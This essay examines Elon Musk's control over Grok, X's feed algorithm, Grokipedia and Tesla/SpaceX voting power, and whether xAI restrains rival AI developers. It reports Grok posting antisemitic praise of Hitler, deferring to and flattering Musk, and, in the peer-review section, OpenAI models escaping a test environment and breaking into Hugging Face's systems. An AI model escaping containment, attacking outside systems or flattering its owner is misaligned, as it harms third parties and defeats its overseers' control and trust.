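For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast got such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reported that the person had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not reveal who it was.

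Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims about the country. This led people to suspect him, but it would also have given an employee reason to think he would approve of the edit. xAI said that someone made the edit deliberately, but there is no public evidence of whether anyone senior asked for it.

xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* described. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

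### Musk's complaints and the posts of July 2025

Musk's personal role is clearest in the summer of 2025. In June, Grok wrote that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reported that Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, which Musk has long worried about.

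This is the closest thing to public evidence of an order from a leader. Chatbots can answer the same question differently by chance, but Musk had announced that he would change this answer.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". A group of American lawmakers wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

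xAI apologized. It said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The update also made Grok draw on the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI removed the old code and published a new prompt.

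xAI almost certainly did not want its product to praise Hitler. It did want a blunter Grok that cared less about giving offence, and it had chosen to add the "politically incorrect" line. The company withdrew that permission after the scandal and restored it on 15 July, The Decoder reported. So the best description is probably a deliberate change with consequences that nobody intended. The episode also revealed a weakness in the remedy from May, because if old instructions could return through another part of the code, the published prompt might not contain everything Grok was being told.

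### Grok looks up its owner, then flatters him

Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described asking it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and watching it search for Musk's posts on the subject. When the news agency AFP asked whether people should colonize Mars, Grok again began with Musk's posts, according to SpaceDaily. The Decoder reported that Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best kind of mango.

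xAI's explanation, which Willison quoted, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said. This is plausible. The Grok 4 system prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) opens by telling the model that xAI built it, and gives it tools for examining posts on X. The model could have put these together without anyone telling it to consult Musk. xAI adjusted the prompt, and the printed version tells Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values".

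Users could read the searches in Grok's log of its reasoning, so this was not a hidden loyalty. But Musk's opinions were reaching people who had not asked for them, probably without anyone having ordered it.

In November 2025 Grok posted replies on X that described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and compared his intellect with Leonardo da Vinci's. Musk said that users had manipulated it with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to elicit absurd answers. Many of the replies later disappeared from X, but xAI does not appear to have published a technical explanation like the one in July. Some flattery is normal in chatbots because people tend to rank agreeable answers highly during training. A tester could check whether Grok's flattery was specific to Musk by asking the same leading questions about another billionaire and comparing the answers.

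### Measuring Grok's politics

Single answers can mislead, since people share the strangest ones. In 2025 the New York Times compared Grok's answers more systematically, in an analysis The Decoder summarized. Reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and repeated the questions with the different system prompts xAI had used over the previous months.

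By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. With the May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the early July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. Its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reported that they had moved further left.

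This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's politics. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so training alone does not explain the shift. Somebody at xAI chose the wording of those instructions, but the comparison doesn't identify who. Grok's answers on social issues suggest that xAI could not steer it very precisely.

By 2026 the system prompt may no longer have been the main cause. In July 2026, Timoneda tested six companies' models with 7,500 scripted conversations, in which otherwise identical users revealed different political views before asking a question. Two of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, also scored all the answers, and the main results held using either model's scores alone. On abortion, a score of 0 meant that it should be illegal in all cases and 10 that it should be legal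 in all cases. Grok 4.3 took no side in 85% of its answers. When it did take a side, its answers averaged about 0.1 for strongly conservative users and about 4 for strongly liberal users, so it agreed with the conservatives but gave the liberals answers near the middle of the scale.

Timoneda had run the same conversations that February on Grok 3, which agreed with both sides. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, so most of the change came from Grok no longer agreeing with liberals. If each refusal is counted as a neutral 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, and someone looking at that average alone might have missed the change.

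On climate change, a higher score meant closer agreement with the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Four of the other models gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer.

Timoneda accessed Grok through xAI's programming interface, so the version on X may behave differently. The change between versions is consistent with Musk's stated wish for a less "woke" chatbot. It could also be a side effect of other training decisions, and Timoneda says outsiders can't observe the cause.

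### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a classifier to estimate whether each sentence seemed to come from a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. About nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones.

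This no longer looks like favouritism towards Republicans once one accounts for each politician's voting record in Congress. On both sites, politicians with more conservative records had more conservative-sounding biographies, but the effect was about twice as large on Grokipedia. Grokipedia also made the most liberal politicians sound more liberal. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. The classifier cannot fully distinguish taking a politician's side from describing that politician's positions.

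They also tested directly for Musk's influence. His political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Those candidates' biographies shifted right by 0.172 on the classifier's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where the PAC had not spent money. The difference is small enough to be chance, though modest favouritism remains possible.

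Vlahos, Bied and De Bie's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four AI models to judge articles about members of government. It found that Grokipedia was biased in favour of most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but was less favourable to those with socially liberal views. Both studies found that Grokipedia is not the neutral reference work xAI advertised, but neither found evidence of an order to help Musk's allies. Grokipedia also stopped reviewing readers' edits around April 2026, so readers lost a way to correct it.

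### Whether X promotes Musk's posts

Musk can influence what people read on X through the ranking algorithm, which determines which posts they see. In February 2023 he reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one of President Biden's about the Super Bowl did better than his own. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount this and add that Musk seemed to confirm it with a joke picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". But *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes that he also denied his posts got special treatment.

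View counts from that month support the report. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose abnormally from 13 to 16 February, while views of Biden's did not. Viewers were no more likely to respond to Musk's posts than before, which suggests that more people were seeing them without finding them more interesting.

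*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined real users' feeds from 11 to 27 February and compared the posts the algorithm selected for each person with those a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment. In a politically balanced group of 376 people, Musk appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones. Biden's official account came second in both, appearing in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. These dates include the days of the suspected boost, so the figures may overstate Musk's usual advantage.

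Right-leaning accounts also gained from the algorithm. That gain disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how provocative an account was, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. An algorithm built to reward attention could therefore have favoured the right without anyone programming it to do so. But Musk's replies and shares may themselves have had a political effect, because he interacted much more with right-leaning accounts.

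The 2024 election is harder to judge. According to The Independent, Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts, more than 56,000 in all. They found a sudden change around 13 July, the day somebody tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him.

| Average change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
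|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.5 times |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 1.3 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.2 times |

Musk's advantage was largest in views, which the ranking affects most directly. That fits a boost, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Musk was already very famous and had just entered a presidential campaign on a day of extraordinary news, so many people who didn't usually read his posts may have come to look. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can settle the question without access to X's systems, and X had restricted what researchers could collect.

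Fortune (2024) set up test accounts on X that October. It reported that Musk's pro-Trump posts appeared in their feeds within two sessions and that choosing "not interested in Elon Musk" did not get rid of them. A few new accounts cannot show how often this happened to ordinary users.

Studies like these measure what people see, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes their minds. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them finished. Compared with the chronological feed, a post in the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative and 3% more likely to be liberal, and posts by news organizations appeared 58% less often.

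People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, but their party loyalties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, perhaps because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

This is the best evidence that X's ranking influences political opinions, but it shows little about Musk's intentions. The experiment took place a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

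X has published much of its ranking code, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the live system depends on something X left out. For example, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the account, but X can replace that number in the live system without changing the public code. Grok now helps to label, moderate and rank posts, and X has not released the prompts or model weights used for this. Someone could use these missing parts to favour a politician, and it would not show in the published code.

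### How much the replies answer

xAI's publication of its prompts deserves real credit. Reporters and users could see the "politically incorrect" instruction and connect it with Grok's behaviour, which they could not have done with a secret one. Old prompts also make it possible to repeat earlier tests. But a prompt reveals nothing about how xAI trained the model, and that matters more if Grok's political lean now comes from training.

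Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that Grok has often contradicted Musk in public, including on immigration and transgender issues. This is evidence that it doesn't simply repeat his opinions. But Musk promised to fix some of those contradictions, so they are better evidence that his control was imperfect than that he wasn't trying to use it.

Other developers make political choices too. OpenAI publishes a specification for how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, but neither company's models are perfectly balanced. In Timoneda's test, answers on abortion from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, roughly the reverse of Grok's pattern. Anthropic's Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of its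 answers to everyone else.

A political lean in Grok therefore does not by itself show that Musk abused his position. xAI stands out because its owner publicly objected to particular answers, promised to change them, and then got different ones. Outsiders can check a model's behaviour against a general rule written in advance, but they cannot predict which answers Musk will object to.

Timoneda's scripts and code are public, and testing one model with them costs little. xAI could run them on each new version of Grok and publish the results. The results would also provide some evidence about harmful manipulation, the newest risk in xAI's safety framework.

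## What has Musk said about his own power, and is a rival company a remedy?

Musk has talked about his own power several times, though xAI's safety frameworks do not discuss it. He has said that he wants enough votes at Tesla to steer its AI and robots, but not so many that nobody could fire him. He does not appear to have said anything similar about xAI. He defends his work there mainly by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that taking part is better than watching. A new competitor can weaken a dominant company, but it does not restrain its own owner, and the checks Musk supports would limit him only a little.

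### Tesla and the "robot army"

In January 2024 Musk held about 13% of Tesla. He wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Fortune (2024) reported that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside Tesla.

He added that with 25% he could still lose if twice as many shareholders voted against him as for him (DailyAI, *Elon Musk would seek greater control of Tesla before advancing AI*, 2024). That is right if everyone votes, because the other shareholders would hold 75%, and a 50 to 25 split against him would become a tie once his own 25 were counted. But Tesla's bylaws required two-thirds of all shares for some decisions (Gerut, *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*, 2025), which made him much harder to beat. The table shows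 how many of the other votes his opponents would need, assuming full turnout.

| Musk's share of the votes | Needed for a simple majority | Needed under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Tesla in 2025) | 57% of the others | 77% of the others |
| 25% (his request) | 67% of the others | 89% of the others |
| Over 80% (SpaceX after its listing) | Impossible | Impossible |

In July 2025 Musk told analysts that he wanted enough control to keep Tesla heading in a good direction, but not so much that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy". He returned to the subject on 22 October, while shareholders were deciding on a pay package that would give him more votes. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot called Optimus and planned a production line for a million a year, with later versions reaching perhaps 100 million. Musk asked whether someone could oust him if he built "this enormous robot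 army". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it rather than control, and a voting share in the mid-twenties, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

In that transcript, Musk says he is uncomfortable "wielding" the army without such influence. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Terrorists' May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk's Trillionaire Status* quotes the word as "building", which is probably right, because he said "building" when he repeated the point a few minutes later.

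In these remarks, Musk treats his power mainly as a safeguard, since the danger he described was somebody else getting the robots. But he also acknowledges it as a possible danger, accepting that he might become unfit and that others should then be able to remove him. Sutskever and Brockman had asked for much the same thing in 2017, when they wanted a way to overrule him at OpenAI.

But Musk was asking shareholders for more votes, so he had a reason to reassure them. On the same call he said Tesla had "investigated every possible way" to get him voting control, including shares with extra votes, and had found that a company cannot create them after going public. He also called ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors how to vote, "corporate terrorists", complaining that index funds follow their advice without thinking for themselves. That is a fair worry about corporate governance,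 but those funds are also among the shareholders most able to outvote him.

Musk could have such shares at SpaceX because it had not yet gone public. According to Wang and Binnie, the company told investors in 2026 that nobody could dismiss him without his consent. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) urged the company in June to list with a single class of voting shares, but SpaceX kept two.

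Musk wanted to be removable at Tesla, but he is not removable at SpaceX, which develops Grok. He could say that the companies need different rules because SpaceX's investors knew the terms when they bought. That difference is harder to defend because, by his own account, SpaceX has the larger and more ambitious AI models. On the October call, he said that Tesla's models were perhaps 5 to 10% of the size of Grok, and that Grok was "trying to solve for artificial general intelligence".

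### What he has said about xAI

In August 2026 Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, the coding company that SpaceX had just bought. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, cites a report in The Information that Musk called it inevitable that people would one day be unable to control AI, and said SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore replied that if nobody can control the technology, it makes no difference who builds it first.

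But a developer who loses control of an AI might still have decided what it values. Musk said something close to this in an October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a translation on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he doubted that people could stay in charge of a machine far more intelligent than they are. He wanted developers to make AI committed to truth and curious about the universe, so that it would find humanity worth preserving.

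Musk's example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. He concluded that developers should never train a model to accept two contradictory claims as true.

If Musk is right that the first developer's choices could outlast human control, that developer would have more power than any company owner has had before. A mistake about what counts as truth might become permanent. Musk therefore has a reason to want Grok to come first, but the same risk should make everyone else ask who can correct him. SpaceX calls Grok "truth-seeking" and defines this as pursuing what is objectively true, but in 2025 Musk promised to fix answers he disliked, including one that several studies supported.

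Isaacson also asked Musk about his change of direction. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He answered that no individual could stop a worldwide race, so he could watch or take part, and by taking part he might be able to steer the technology. He was presenting his own position as a safeguard.

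SpaceX's listing documents describe Musk's power in commercial terms. The company told investors that its computing, Grok and its access to X's data together create "a significant strategic advantage". It also listed Musk's public statements among its business risks and mentioned that he had been a senior adviser to the president, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). Both passages concern effects on shareholders, so neither describes his power as a danger to the public or a protection for it.

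### The counterweight argument

Musk's answer to Isaacson explains why he takes part in AI development, but not why his taking part makes anyone safer. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Musk does.
2. Such AI is more dangerous if one developer is far ahead than if several are close together.
3. xAI can get close enough to the leaders to restrain them.
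4. xAI does not add dangers as large as the ones it reduces.

If all four are true, people are safer with xAI than without it.

The first premise is well supported, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all training large models before xAI existed. Musk therefore could not have prevented powerful AI by staying out, but he may still have changed its pace by joining.

The second depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. If one company's AI can find software flaws and another's can repair them just as fast, having several strong developers helps. If a single attacker can do terrible damage before anyone responds, each additional developer is another possible source of disaster, and equally strong rivals offer little protection.

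The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Grok 4 matched or beat the best models on several tests in July 2025. A year later, Musk conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and said of his earlier view, "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). A company that trails the leader still gives customers an alternative, but it is less useful against a leader whose unreleased model can do things that no other model can.

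Musk's remark to the Cursor staff also fits badly with the argument, because a developer that gets there first and stays ahead has the kind of lead that is dangerous according to the second premise. The counterweight argument gives xAI a reason to catch up with its rivals, but not to overtake them all, which Musk plainly wants to do.

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, and the answer depends on which kind of concentration is at stake.

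A new competitor helps most with market power, and customers would benefit whatever Musk's motives were. American competition agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. If ChatGPT had 80% of the chatbot market, as X and xAI alleged, and Gemini had 10% and Claude and Grok 5% each, the total would be 6,550. If Grok then took ten points from ChatGPT, the total would fall to 5,250. That is a large improvement, but the agencies' 2023 guidelines call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

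**Personal control.** The people who run other AI developers keep their votes, and xAI adds one more person in a similar position. Rivalry might still protect the public if it made attempted abuses less likely to succeed. Suppose the leaders of four developers each have a 2% chance of trying to seize power with AI, and half of such attempts would succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. Adding a fifth such leader would leave the total at about 4% only if the extra competition cut the success rate from 50% to 40%.

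These figures are invented, but they show why the order of arrival matters. The first rival to a company that nobody else can resist could plausibly cut the success rate a great deal, while a fifth rival would probably reduce it much less. The argument was therefore stronger for OpenAI in 2015, when Google seemed to have no serious challenger, than for xAI in 2023.

xAI gives governments another AI developer to buy from, so they depend less on any one company. Voters also gain something if they can compare chatbots with different owners. But Musk entered the market with political ambitions and a social network, X, and another chatbot does not reduce his influence over what people see there.

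Another competitor may also make the others hurry. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months testing a model and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. SpaceX advertises its speed to investors, saying that Grok took less time after its first release to reach the leading level on a test of scientific reasoning than other major developers reported for their models. It is hard to say how much xAI has sped up the race, because the other companies were already competing fiercely. xAI has probably also sped it up somewhat by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, which lets them train larger models.

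### Releasing Grok's weights

Musk could limit his own advantage by giving the technology away. On 17 March 2024, seventeen days after he first sued OpenAI, xAI released the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. This was the raw version, before it was trained to be a chat assistant. In August 2025 the company released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. Its licence is stricter and bars people from using the model to train other companies' models. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

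These releases have some value as a check. Researchers can run the models without xAI's system prompt, search them for hidden loyalties, and keep their copies even if Musk regrets releasing them. But Grok 4 was already on sale when xAI released Grok 2.5, so nobody could use the released model to inspect the one the public was using. The year-old model also gave rivals little help. OpenAI, which Musk had sued partly for being closed, released two smaller models that same month under the more permissive Apache licence.

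xAI has a respectable reason for holding back its newest weights. Once they are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the company cannot recall them. Musk accepted this point in 2016, when he agreed with Sutskever that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. If he still believes it, open release will be least available as a limit on his power when Grok is most powerful.

### Letting rivals inspect new models

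In July 2026 Musk proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models before release. He told The Economist that they should hold a call about safety and security every few weeks and get a week or two of early access to each other's new models. The government would step in only if a company raised a problem that the developer was not dealing with. He wanted this to start "immediately" and said that "competitors can keep each other honest", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

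This would be a real concession if it covered Grok. Engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI would know how to test the model for dangerous abilities, deception or political bias. Musk objected that few government officials understand the technology well enough to judge a release, and that objection has some merit. xAI promises no outside review in its safety framework, so two weeks of testing by skilled competitors would be an improvement.

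However, a reviewing company might exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook one in the hope of getting the same favour later. Musk's plan, as Quiroz-Gutierrez described it, doesn't let the reviewers stop a release themselves. Two weeks is also a short time to find a loyalty that somebody has deliberately hidden.

A larger gap is that the review would begin only when a company was ready to release a model. The day after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This happened during an internal evaluation, before the kind of review he proposed would have started. An owner who used an unreleased model for his own purposes would also avoid review.

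xAI could begin without waiting for an agreement, by offering rivals early access to Grok. It could also join the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI was not a member, and also that the members do not show one another their unreleased models, so Musk was asking for more than the Forum does.

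### The call to slow down, and the lawsuit it drew

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing AI progress for the sake of safety. Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Less than a month earlier, Musk had told Cursor's staff that they needed to build the technology before anyone else. The two positions can be consistent, since someone may think it foolish to slow down alone but sensible if everybody does. A collective slowdown would address the worry that xAI adds to the race. It would also suit a company that is behind, because a pause by the leaders gives it time to catch up. Whatever Musk's motive, a slower pace would not change who directs Grok.

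Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the developers illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, making subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* names SpaceX as the defendant and describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

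The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day might count as evidence of one, but competitors may lawfully reach similar views and state them in public. They may also lobby the government together, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety discussions. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs could use that reply to argue that the companies meant to act without one.

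The case also exposes a tension in Musk's position. The counterweight argument relies on developers competing hard enough to restrain one another, while a slowdown and peer review require them to cooperate. Antitrust law generally favours competition and treats cooperation between rivals as suspect. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, a complaint about concentrated power that Musk might have made in 2015. A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would not need to make agreements with their competitors.

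### Whether inconsistency counts against him

Even if Musk applies one standard to others and another to himself, his claims about them could still be true. Whether Google had too much power in 2015 depends on facts about Google, and whether Apple shut out Grok depends on Apple's contracts and how people use their phones.

Musk's conduct matters more when a claim rests on his word. If he testifies that he would have given up control of OpenAI, people may reasonably consider what he did with control elsewhere. His conduct also matters when he recommends a remedy. Someone who thinks AI should not be under one person's control, but proposes another company that he controls, needs to explain why that company would not have the same fault.

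A plaintiff also doesn't have to challenge its own conduct. Courts decide whether the defendant broke the law, and others can sue the plaintiff, as Eliza Labs sued X. If only blameless companies could sue, many violations would go unpunished.

A smaller firm may also have fewer obligations. Antitrust law already treats a dominant company more strictly than a small one, and on this view Musk can demand more of OpenAI and Google than of xAI without being inconsistent. His admission that Anthropic was ahead supports him, since there is less reason to fear a company that is behind. But it also weakens his other defence, because the further xAI falls behind, the less it can do to restrain other companies.

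Critics can answer that market share is a poor guide if AGI is close. If a developer a year behind the leader had models that learned to do most of its research, making its progress five times as fast as the leader's, it would catch up in three months and then pull ahead. Most customers would not have switched by then, so its market share would still look harmless, and outsiders might not know what it had.

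Musk's record shows how unreliable these rankings are. In 2018 he said OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google, and in 2026 he admitted he had misjudged Anthropic. A fourth-place company could also surprise people, particularly one with some of the world's largest clusters of AI chips.

The critics' answer has limits. A developer that trails is still less likely to reach AGI first than one that leads, so its position is some evidence. The same reasoning also applies to Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and anyone else who might make a sudden advance. It mainly affects when a developer should accept limits on its owner's power. While a company is behind, its owner gives up little by accepting a rule that lets other people overrule him, because he does not yet have much power. Once it is ahead, he has far more to lose and other people are less able to make him agree. Sutskever and Brockman asked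 Musk for such a rule while OpenAI still had nothing to sell.
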